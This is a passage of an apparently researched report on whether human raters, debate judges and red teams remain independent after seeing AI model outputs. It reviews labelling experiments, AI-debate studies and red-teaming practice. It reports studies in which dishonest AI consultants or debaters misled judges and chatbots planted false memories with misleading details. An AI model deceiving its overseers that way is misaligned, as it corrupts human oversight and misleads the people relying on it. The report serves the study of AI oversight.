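Developers often collect several judgements of each pair of responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of comparisons, required three to five independent annotators per sample. Working independently stops annotators from copying one another, but they could still share a standard that they all learned from reading the output of similar models.

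Developers also choose which comparisons to train on. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's raters graded the strength of each preference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and Meta trained its reward model only on the top two. This removes many close calls, where people are probably easiest to sway. But a rater who has absorbed a model's standard could also report a strong preference, which would stay in the training data.

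### Edits and critiques

In Meta's process, after raters chose the answer they preferred, they improved it by editing it themselves or telling the model what to change. The edited version then ranked above the original in the training data. The model's text is on the screen during editing, so the risk of misattribution comes later, when the same person writes a demonstration or reference answer on the same subject. In the memory experiments, students were most likely to claim someone else's idea as their own after improving it.

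*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for which NVIDIA collected critiques and edits from more than 7,000 annotators. Those who wrote critiques read two answers from different models, one after the other, and could look at both again before they finished. A critique of one answer can therefore contain an idea from the other. For example, an annotator who has just read advice to set a fourteen-day deadline may criticise the next answer for leaving it out, and believe that they would have noticed the omission anyway.

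Separate annotators then used the critiques to edit the answers. They kept most of the model's text, so answers that the dataset presents as human edits are still largely written by a model. Wang and colleagues also classed edits as bad when editors followed their own opinions and ignored the critiques. This rule makes sense for training a model to apply feedback, but it leaves editors little room for independent judgement.

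NVIDIA's method for selecting critiques could also hide contamination. Wang and colleagues kept only the three annotators who agreed most about how helpful an answer was, because they had found that outliers tended to be mistaken. This rule works when annotators make different mistakes. But if four annotators had absorbed the same view from a model and the fifth had not, it would discard the fifth.

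### Demonstrations, reference answers and grading criteria

People who write ideal answers rely on source memory the most, because they start with a blank page and write what comes to mind. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows a worker at Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each question, and then a detailed list of criteria for judging answers to it.

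Writing the answer before the criteria helps because the criteria can then come from the writer's own idea of a good answer. But the client cancelled the project within days, and the worker's next project was to evaluate real conversations between users and a chatbot. This is one person's story, told under a pseudonym, but it shows how quickly the same person can move between writing standards and reading model output. If the projects had come in the opposite order, she would have written her ideal answers with the chatbot's answers fresh in her memory.

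Criteria can also change while people read outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners built automatic checks for a model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in tweets. They marked its outputs as good or bad and chose the criteria for the checks. The paper describes how people needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were.

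Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. For instance, two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model failed, they wanted to require this only of most entities. Adding a criterion for a new kind of mistake is ordinary learning, but relaxing one because the model often breaks it moves the standard towards the model's behaviour. The practitioners probably knew why they had changed their minds, so this is closer to carry-over than to source misattribution. Graders who later receive the finished list would be unable to tell that criteria had been changed to fit the model.

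The practitioners could also ask GPT-4 to suggest criteria, and eight of them were pleasantly surprised at how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. One first complained that seven suggestions were too many, then deleted some and found that the rest covered everything. They may have recognised criteria they already held, or they may have adopted suggestions that sounded right. The study doesn't show which happened, because six of the nine asked for suggestions before writing any criteria or grading any outputs. Having everyone write their own list first would have helped.

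### Repeat ratings and "gold" labels

Teams sometimes ask a rater to judge the same item twice, to see whether the judgement is stable. The choice blindness experiments suggest that the second answer may not be independent of the first. A rater who has forgotten that an AI's critique prompted the first verdict could repeat it, although there is little direct evidence that this happens. A rater may also repeat a verdict on purpose. One of the nine practitioners twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

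A "gold" label is one that a team treats as the right answer when scoring a model or checking other raters. To save effort, teams often have a model suggest labels for people to correct, which researchers call pre-annotation. The finished label looks like a human judgement, so anyone who uses it later has to know how the team made it. A developer who forgets that a model drafted the label also makes a kind of source error, although the missing information is in the project's records rather than in a rater's memory.

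### Raters who ask a chatbot themselves

Some raters see model output that the developer never showed them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform had used a language model when asked to summarise texts.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. Most of the 44 excluded the text they suspected, but six kept it in their data without marking it. The survey measured how many researchers noticed the practice, not how many workers do it.

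Some paid feedback workers also use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for doing so. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that some of the company's contractors had used AI to rate AI outputs. NVIDIA let its annotators check facts on the internet but banned them from using language models.

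A rater who pastes in a chatbot's answer knows its source, so this is usually concealment rather than a memory error. But a rater might also ask a chatbot about deposit disputes for reasons unrelated to work, then write a reference answer about them a week later. That rater could forget the source, as Zindulka's participants often did, and the developer would have no record of the conversation.

### How far do suggestions move labels?

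Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect of AI suggestions on more than 7,000 annotations by 410 online workers. The workers read excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination, and chose which of 20 labels applied to each. The labels covered themes such as distrust of vaccines and the influence of family and friends. These judgements are subjective, and even without AI the workers' agreement was only low or moderate.

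Five people labelled each of the 200 excerpts in each condition. A control group worked without suggestions. The other groups saw labels from GPT-4 in one of three forms:

- a list headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- labels already highlighted on the form.

The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the human raters also applied, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

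| Raters who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three forms of suggestion. Highlighted labels produced the most unanimous agreement, and naming AI as the source did not noticeably change how helpful people found the suggestions. Suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, also had a strong effect.

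Majority voting can make a shift look larger than it was for any individual rater. If each of five raters independently has a 45% chance of applying one of the model's labels, a majority will apply it 41% of the time. If suggestions raise each rater's chance to 70%, a majority will apply it 84% of the time. A 25-point change in individuals becomes a 43-point change in the vote. Real raters don't behave so neatly, because some excerpts are much clearer than others, but the example shows why adding votes doesn't cancel out an influence that all the raters share.

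People took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them. They also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the difference. They reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but the failure rate on questions that checked their understanding was similar across groups, at 11.6% overall. A rater's confidence is therefore a poor sign that suggestions have improved the work.

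### The same model gets a better score

Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels as gold labels to grade GPT-4. They graded it with F1, a common score for labelling tasks that combines two measures:

- Precision (*P*) is the share of the labels applied by the model that are also in the gold labels.
- Recall (*R*) is the share of the gold labels that the model found.

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

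The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both measures are high. Schroeder and colleagues calculated a weighted version of it for each label. On average, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. The score for labels about health education and support from community organisations rose the most, from 0.20 to 0.76. It rose for 19 of the 20 labels.

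The change also affected what the labels seemed to show about New Yorkers. Raters found only four excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccination decision on data when they labeled without suggestions, but 19 with suggestions, which tied reliance on data for second place among the personal motives for vaccination. A health department could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

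Taking suggestions from one model and testing another may not solve the problem. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people (0.47 and 0.44), so labels that move towards GPT-4's will probably move towards Llama's too.

The experiment shows that human review did not make these labels independent of the model. There were no expert labels for comparison, so we can't tell which labels were better, and GPT-4 may have identified themes that hurried workers had missed. The experiment also provides no evidence about source misattribution, because the suggestions stayed on the screen and nobody retested the workers without them.

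### Which wrong suggestions do people accept?

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with known answers so they could count the errors that people let through. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on this task. They scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

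People caught 82% of the figures with mistakes such as two swapped digits and about 77% of those that belonged to another year or emissions category, but only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules about which emissions count. Reviewers may therefore be least useful for errors of interpretation, which are probably the errors developers most need them to catch.

Some of these misses came from the difficulty of the task rather than from trusting the AI. For one table, the suggested figure was right but took specialist knowledge to confirm, and only 21% of answers were correct. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the suggestions changed people's labels.

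Disagreeing took more work for half of the participants, who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer wrong suggestions than the other group, but also fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was about the same (68% and 66%). In signal detection terms, the extra work raised their threshold for objecting but did little to improve their ability to tell right from wrong. A feedback platform that requires a written reason only when a rater rejects the model's answer could have the same effect.

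Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions in a row. People with more favourable attitudes towards AI missed more errors. Beck and colleagues measured those attitudes in a separate survey a week earlier, which fewer than half of the participants took. Attitudes may also correlate with other differences between people, so choosing sceptical raters might not reduce missed errors as much.

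Crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies of automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice. Nine studies found evidence of it and four did not. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the other studies that tested experts this way found much weaker bias. Lawyers who write reference answers about deposit disputes may therefore resist a wrong suggestion better than Schroeder's or Beck's participants. However, that evidence is about advice people can see while they work. Expertise may offer less protection against forgetting the source of an idea, because sound legal advice from a model would seem especially familiar to a lawyer.

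### Why more agreement can mean worse labels

An invented example shows how exposure can improve a model's score while making the human labels worse. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the model is right on 60% of items, an unexposed rater is right on 75%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 45% of items (0.60 × 0.75) and both are wrong on 10% (0.40 × 0.25), so they agree on 55%.

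Suppose the rater adopts the model's answer on a random 30% of items and judges the rest alone. On the adopted items, the rater always agrees with the model and is right as often as the model is.

- Agreement: 0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 55% = 68.5%
- Rater's accuracy: 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 75% = 70.5%

| | Unexposed rater | Exposed rater |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model's accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Rater's accuracy | 75% | 70.5% |
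| Agreement with the model | 55% | 68.5% |
| Items on which both are wrong | 10% | 19% |

A developer who treats the rater's labels as correct would measure a 13.5-point improvement even though the model had not changed. Even a model that guessed at random would agree with the exposed rater on 65% of items, and so appear better than the 60% model did with an unexposed rater.

Teams often save money by checking only the items on which the rater and the model disagree. This check would miss the items in the last row, where both give the same wrong answer. These make up 10% of items with an unexposed rater and 19% with an exposed one.

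### How many raters is that really?

Developers collect several labels for each item in the hope that individual mistakes will cancel out. How well this works depends on whether people make the same mistakes. The effective number of raters is the number of fully independent raters whose average label would be equally reliable:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of raters and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means the raters' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always make the same errors. Five raters whose errors correlate at 0.3 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 2.3 independent raters. Adding more raters helps little, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would count as only 3.3.

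In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of statements were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. Each item already had answers from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. The models' errors had correlations of 0.33 to 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. On one dataset, when all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

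Human raters were more independent of one another than language models were. Kohli estimated that ten human labels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between raters. Five such raters would count as 3.0 to 3.8 independent ones. If the correlation were 0.3, a human panel's labels would be almost as redundant as those of a language model panel.

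Adopting a model's answers could be enough to make raters' errors correlate. If the five raters from the previous example each adopt the model's answer on a different random 30% of items, their errors correlate at about 0.10. If they all adopt it on the same 30%, perhaps because those items are hard, the correlation is about 0.37, and the five raters provide only as much information as 2.0 independent raters.

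Exposure also lowers the accuracy of the majority vote by about 9 or 10 points, compared with 4.5 points for each rater. A majority of five unexposed raters would be right on 90% of items, while a majority of five exposed raters would be right on 79 to 81%, depending on whether the raters adopted the answers to different items or the same ones.

Beck and colleagues warn that studies of pre-annotation often measure quality by how well annotators agree, which can overstate quality when the annotators have all seen the same suggestions. They also cite earlier work in which the errors left after pre-annotation were more systematic than the errors people made without it. Systematic errors are the hardest to remove by collecting more votes.

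### When the model is better than the rater

So far, the example has assumed a model that is worse than its raters. Many models are now better than a typical rater at many tasks, and exposure to their answers can improve the labels. If the model is right on 90% of items and everything else stays the same, a rater who adopts 30% of its answers improves from 75% to 79.5% accuracy. Real raters could gain more if they tend to adopt the model's answer when it is right.

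*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which people labelled short texts in several languages by what they revealed about the speaker. Annotators saw a model's labels only after making their own initial judgement. In several cases, the model's labels correctly captured something the annotators had overlooked, such as that someone who says "This doesn't look vegetarian!" in Italian is probably a vegetarian. If the annotators had never seen the model's labels, these mistakes would have stayed in the data.

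Exposure improves accuracy less when several people label each item. In the example with the 90% model, the majority vote of five unexposed raters is already right on 90% of items, and exposure raises this only to between 90 and 92%.

Even when exposure makes labels more accurate on average, it makes them less useful for finding the model's errors. On items the model gets wrong, an unexposed rater answers correctly, and so contradicts the model, 75% of the time. An exposed rater adopts the model's wrong answer on 30% of these items and contradicts the model on only 52.5%. A majority vote of five raters would catch 90% of the model's errors without exposure, but only 55 to 63% with it. These figures don't depend on the model's accuracy, as long as raters are equally likely to adopt its right and wrong answers.

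That tradeoff may be acceptable for training data but usually isn't for a test set, so it is worth recording which raters had seen the model's answers.

Preference labels raise a different problem because there may be no correct answer. If a developer wants to learn whether tenants prefer blunt or gentle advice, each tenant's own preference is the information. A model might predict the majority's preference very accurately, but if a rater from the minority adopts that prediction, the developer loses the information about that rater's own preference.

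In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure what people add beyond a model's answers. Suppose a model has labelled two comments as toxic. Their score compares how often two raters give the same label to the same comment with how often one rater's label for the first comment matches the other's label for the second. If both raters copy the model, these matches are equally common and the score is about zero. If they have read the comments, they should agree more often about the same comment, which makes the score positive.

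The method doesn't need correct answers, and in tests it worked well against simulated cheaters who copied some of their labels. But Zhang and colleagues warn that it may fail when a rater forms a view and then combines it with the model's. Detecting that might require checking a substantial number of labels against known answers. A conscientious rater who has absorbed some of a model's opinions is more like this kind of rater than like a cheater, and so would also be hard to detect.

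## Does a judge of an AI debate reach an independent verdict?

A judge can reach an independent verdict, but only by keeping track of who made each claim and whether anyone checked it. Experiments show that debate often helps people pick the right answer, but none of the experiments described below tested whether judges could still tell a debater's claim from a quotation, or from something they had believed before the debate.

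Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested that two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question while a person decides which is right. Developers would train the AIs to win. Each debater can expose the other's false claims, so honesty should be the best strategy as long as lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge only has to recognise which claims withstood the other side's criticism, and can do this without already knowing the answer.

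### What independence can mean here

The judge of an AI debate should weigh each claim by who made it and whether anyone checked it, and should bring in nothing from earlier debates. This standard is more useful than the definition of contamination used so far, which would count every verdict the debate changes as contaminated. That definition can't be right for debate, which only works if the arguments influence the judge.

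Suppose two AIs argue about whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit. Both have read the lease, but the judge has not. The judge could lose track of a source in three ways:

- The landlord's debater asserts, without quoting anything, that the lease requires professional cleaning. The judge later remembers this as something the lease says.
- One debater mentions that the flat was clean when the tenant left. Coming from the landlord's side, this is a damaging admission, but from the tenant's side it is just part of the case. A judge who forgets which debater said it will give it the wrong weight.
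- The judge finds an argument convincing and comes to believe that they had thought so all along. The debater now seems to have the support of a second, independent opinion.

The third error makes a judge overconfident because they count the same argument twice. If an undecided judge hears an argument that justifies odds of three to one, they should be 75% sure. If they also count it as their own earlier opinion, the odds become nine to one, or 90%.

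A transcript on the screen should prevent most confusion about who said what. Confusion is more likely when the debate is too long to reread, the judge decides after a break, or one person judges many debates on similar subjects.

### Repeated claims and discredited sources

Claims can also gain credibility just because people hear them again. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty appeared each time. The students' belief in these rose, whether they were true or false, while their belief in the others did not. A debater who repeats a point in every round might gain credibility in the same way, without adding any evidence.

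A claim from a distrusted source can become more persuasive when people stop connecting it with that source. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave students articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. One article, on atomic submarines, supposedly came from either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, the trusted sources changed more opinions. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, partly because students had moved towards the views of the distrusted sources.

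Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. It can occur even when people could still recall the source, since the content may come to mind without it. When Kelman and Hovland (1953) reminded people of the source, the difference in influence between trusted and distrusted speakers returned.

Later researchers often failed to reproduce the effect. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988) obtained it reliably when people read a message before learning it was untrustworthy, but not when they learned this first. Debates follow the riskier order, because a rebuttal comes after the claim it discredits. A judge may weigh the claim and rebuttal correctly during the debate, then remember only the claim when a similar case comes up a month later. No published experiment appears to have tested this with debate judges.

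### Debates about a text the judge has not read

Debate's early successes came from experiments that left little room for source errors. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, many of them from a university debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued about a question on it. The judges could see only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations to show that they were exact.

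Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time.

Judges gave their probabilities before the arguments began, and these were nearly always close to 50%. They judged only one question about each story, so they could not bring in facts from an earlier debate. The transcript stayed on the screen, next to a list of the quotations in the order they appear in the story. These precautions made the experiment a good test of whether argument helps, but it is poorly suited to studying what happens when judges rely on memory.

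In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had decided after one round, before either debater had replied to the other's opening claims. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, judges had missed a clear argument from the honest side.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer helped. Judges were right 78% of the time, compared with 80% for consultancy. In GPT-4's debates, 35% of the quoted text had already appeared, compared with 3% in human debates. Michael and colleagues did not test whether this repetition made the claims more believable.

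AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. With these labels, judges had much less source monitoring to do themselves.

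Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not find out. Verifying a quotation only proves that the words are in the text, so the judge must still separate the wording from a debater's interpretation of it.

### Judges who already have an opinion

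Most people already have opinions about vaccines and masks, but not about an obscure science-fiction story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged the truth of factual claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

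When judges started with the right answer and a single dishonest consultant argued against it, only 49% kept it. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

Recording a judge's first answer lets researchers see whether a debate changed the judge's mind, but in this experiment AI had already influenced some first answers. Judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, all about COVID-19, so an argument about masks in one session could have shaped their "initial" view of a related claim in the next. Glickman and Sharot found this kind of drift when people judged faces. Rahman and colleagues could look for it by checking whether judges' initial answers moved towards arguments they had heard in earlier sessions.

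In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by showing each participant only one debate. Their 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. It went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

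The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, and if many of its members were guessing, guessing again would have moved its score closer to 50% anyway. The final scores of the two groups differed by about 9 points.

Another group in the same experiment read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, up from 50.6% before the debate. The difference could be due to chance, but this is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring what judges carry over from one case to another. Carry-over helps if the judge believed the honest debater, but otherwise it can spread the error to the next case.

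Carro and colleagues also found that combining judges' separate votes was more accurate than having them discuss the debate. The combined vote, weighted by confidence, was right 65.3% of the time after a debate, up from 45.8% before it. When judges talked to each other after the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63%.

In practice, judges often know the model's own answer and that the model is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with 192 people, who each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants first gave their own answer and then questioned a chatbot that was right about three of the four. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

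The arguments made no reliable difference to overall accuracy. People who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. However, those who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions it got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison on those questions, so it needs a separate test. If the result holds up, reading both sides makes people more independent of the model without making them more accurate on average, because the model is usually right.

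### Rhetoric and speaking order

Judges may remember who said what and still be swayed by how they said it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge one debate each about who was guilty in a detective story they had not read. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add anchoring, logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary arguments might have less effect.

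People who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the rhetoric may have made it less persuasive. But they identified the side after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to call a side biased when they have already decided against it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 59% of the time even when wrong. The study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain part of this pattern.

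The order effect might still involve a source error. The first speaker opened with a selection of true facts that favoured one side. A judge could easily mistake this for a neutral account of the case and measure the second speaker's version against it. Liu and colleagues did not ask judges where they thought the opening facts came from.

The table shows which of these experiments guarded against source errors.

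| Study | Could judges meet related material twice? | Did anyone check quotations? | Did judges give a view first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | No, one question per story | Yes | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | No, each story appeared once | Yes | No, the comparison was with unaided answers |
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes, many claims about COVID-19 | Debaters cited reference sources | Yes |
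| Recchia and colleagues | No, one question per subject | No | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues | No, one debate each | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | No, one debate each | No, but debaters had to keep to the story's facts | No |

### Can judges learn which AI to trust?

Remembering who made a claim helps only if the judge knows how reliable that speaker is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

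When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate adviser 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded participants 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, which was not a reliable difference. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

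Debate judges will seldom get such feedback, because debate is meant for questions whose answers the supervisors don't know. An opponent can supply some of it by exposing false claims, but the advisers in this experiment had no opponent. Two debaters can also accuse each other of lying, and then the judge needs some other way to decide which accusation to believe.

### False memories after talking to a chatbot

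The best evidence that people credit an AI's claims to a text comes from research on false memories. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Four groups then either read an AI-written summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and the AI either kept to the facts or mixed in false details. A fifth group did neither. Each group had 36 people, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. All participants then said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article.

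People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories. The paper's abstract also describes an increase among people who had read the misleading summary, but Hedrih reports that this increase was too small to rule out chance. The chatbot may have had a larger effect than the summary because people took an active part in the conversation or spent longer on the false details.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. When a chatbot asked the questions, people formed false memories for 36.4% of the misleading points, compared with 21.6% for a written survey and 10.8% in a control group. A week later, the chatbot group had the same number of false memories.

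A judge with one dishonest adviser may, like the participants in *Slip Through the Chat*, credit a text with a claim that only an AI made. Those participants had read the article themselves, but debate judges usually have not read the source, so they have no memory of it that could contradict a false claim. They do know that everything they have heard about the source came through a debater. Judges in consultancy experiments also know that the adviser may be arguing for the wrong answer, and in a debate an opponent can object.

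It is also unclear how many of these errors were false memories. Someone who had forgotten a detail might reasonably assume that a chatbot discussing the article had described it correctly, and so answer "yes". A judge could make the same assumption about a debater who sounds well informed.

### A test of judges' source memory

To find out whether debate judges make these errors, researchers could have working raters judge deposit disputes without seeing the leases. The raters would write down their view and their reasons before each debate. Every debate would contain several test claims, such as the cleaning requirement, which one rater would see as a verified quotation, another would see as an unsupported assertion by the landlord's debater, and a third would not see at all. Some claims would come up once and others three times.

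After the verdict, the researchers would take away the transcript, then question half of the raters immediately and the other half a week later. For each claim, raters would say whether it came from the lease, the tenant's debater, the landlord's debater, or their own view before the debate, or they would answer "I have not seen this". The researchers would check these answers against the written record, including whether raters had held the view before the debate.

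The claims a rater had never seen would serve as the baseline, since some raters would credit a plausible claim to the lease anyway.

Finally, the raters would judge a new dispute in which a claim from the first debate was relevant but nobody mentioned it. If unsupported claims from the first debate changed these verdicts, the verdicts would not be independent of that debate, however well the raters had judged it.

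## Are red teams independent once they have seen the same outputs?

Two red teams that start from the same examples are not searching independently, even if they never speak to each other. If both report the same failure, the examples may have led them to it, and if neither finds anything new, they may have looked in the same places. Few studies have tested this on human red teams, so much of the evidence comes from studies of designers, writers and AI agents.

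In red teaming, testers write inputs meant to make a model misbehave, read the outputs and report what went wrong. Someone testing a model that advises on rental deposits might discover that it gives tenants in Scotland the rules for England. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the main aim is coverage, meaning a view of everything harmful the model might do. Nobody can read every possible output, so a developer has to estimate how many failures remain from the ones found.

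A second red team can help judge whether many failures remain unfound. If it knows nothing about the first team's work and finds only the same failures, there are probably few left that such teams could find. The same result is much weaker evidence if the second team started from the first team's report.

Companies also use "independent" to mean free from conflicts of interest. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists independent assessment among the benefits of outside testers because it reduces such conflicts. But an outside expert with no stake in the company can still spend a week following up ideas from its staff.

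### Variants that seem new

Asking testers for failures that nobody has reported is much like the generate-new task, in which people sometimes offer ideas they have already heard. Suppose the briefing includes the Scottish example, and a tester tries Wales, then Northern Ireland, and reports two failures. Both are new, but they come from the same idea, that the model confuses jurisdictions. Without the example, the tester might have found that the model gives worse advice to tenants who write in broken English.

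Familiarity helps people reject an exact repeat, but it gives less protection here because the variant is unfamiliar. The tester may know that the example inspired it, or may believe that they would have thought of Wales anyway. Only that belief could be source misattribution, but the search becomes narrower in both cases. Examples from a laboratory's own safety staff may be especially influential, since people in the experiments by Bink and colleagues repeated more ideas when they believed experts had supplied them.

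### Fixation on an example

Design researchers call unintentional conformity to existing ideas "fixation". *Exposure effects in design idea generation* describes how Jansson and Smith demonstrated it in 1991. Half of their participants saw a picture of an example design before they started, and the other half saw only the problem. On all four problems, which included designing a bicycle rack for a car and a spill-proof coffee cup, people who had seen the example reused its features unusually often. Some of the copied features contradicted the brief, and people copied them even when the instructions told them not to.

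Most of these participants were senior engineering students, but *Idea fixation in design* notes that one experiment used professional engineers. Purcell and Gero later found fixation among mechanical engineers but not among industrial designers. Training may therefore affect fixation, and experienced red-teamers might resist an example better than the students did.

An AI assistant doesn't necessarily help people get away from an example they have seen. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues showed 60 people an example, a robot with 14 distinctive features, then gave them 20 minutes to sketch as many different chatbot avatars as they could. Twenty worked without help, 20 could use Google Images and 20 could use the image generator Midjourney.

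In the study's statistical model, a typical sketch repeated about 24% of the example's features when people had no help, 33% with image search and 35% with the image generator. The two tools differed little, so this extra repetition is not specific to AI. People using the image generator also seemed to produce fewer and less varied sketches, though the evidence for this was weaker.

The prompts may explain why the generator did not help. Of the 117 prompts, 57% contained a word such as "robot" or "chatbot", and 44% of the resulting images showed humanoid robots much like the example. Images with more of the example's features tended to be followed by sketches with more of them (correlation 0.56). A tester who asks an AI for ideas using the briefing's wording could similarly get the briefing's ideas back.

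Some people avoided copying the example robot but copied the AI's images instead. One typed "goddess" and drew three similar women's faces. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement" and note that their score doesn't detect it, because it only counts features from the original example. A red team could likewise miss copying from the AI's suggestions if it only checked its findings for similarity to the briefing.

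### When everyone uses the same AI

AI suggestions can improve each person's work while making the group's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could request one story idea from GPT-4, others could request up to five, and the rest worked alone. Readers rated the stories 5.4% more novel when writers could request one idea and 8.1% more novel when they could request up to five.

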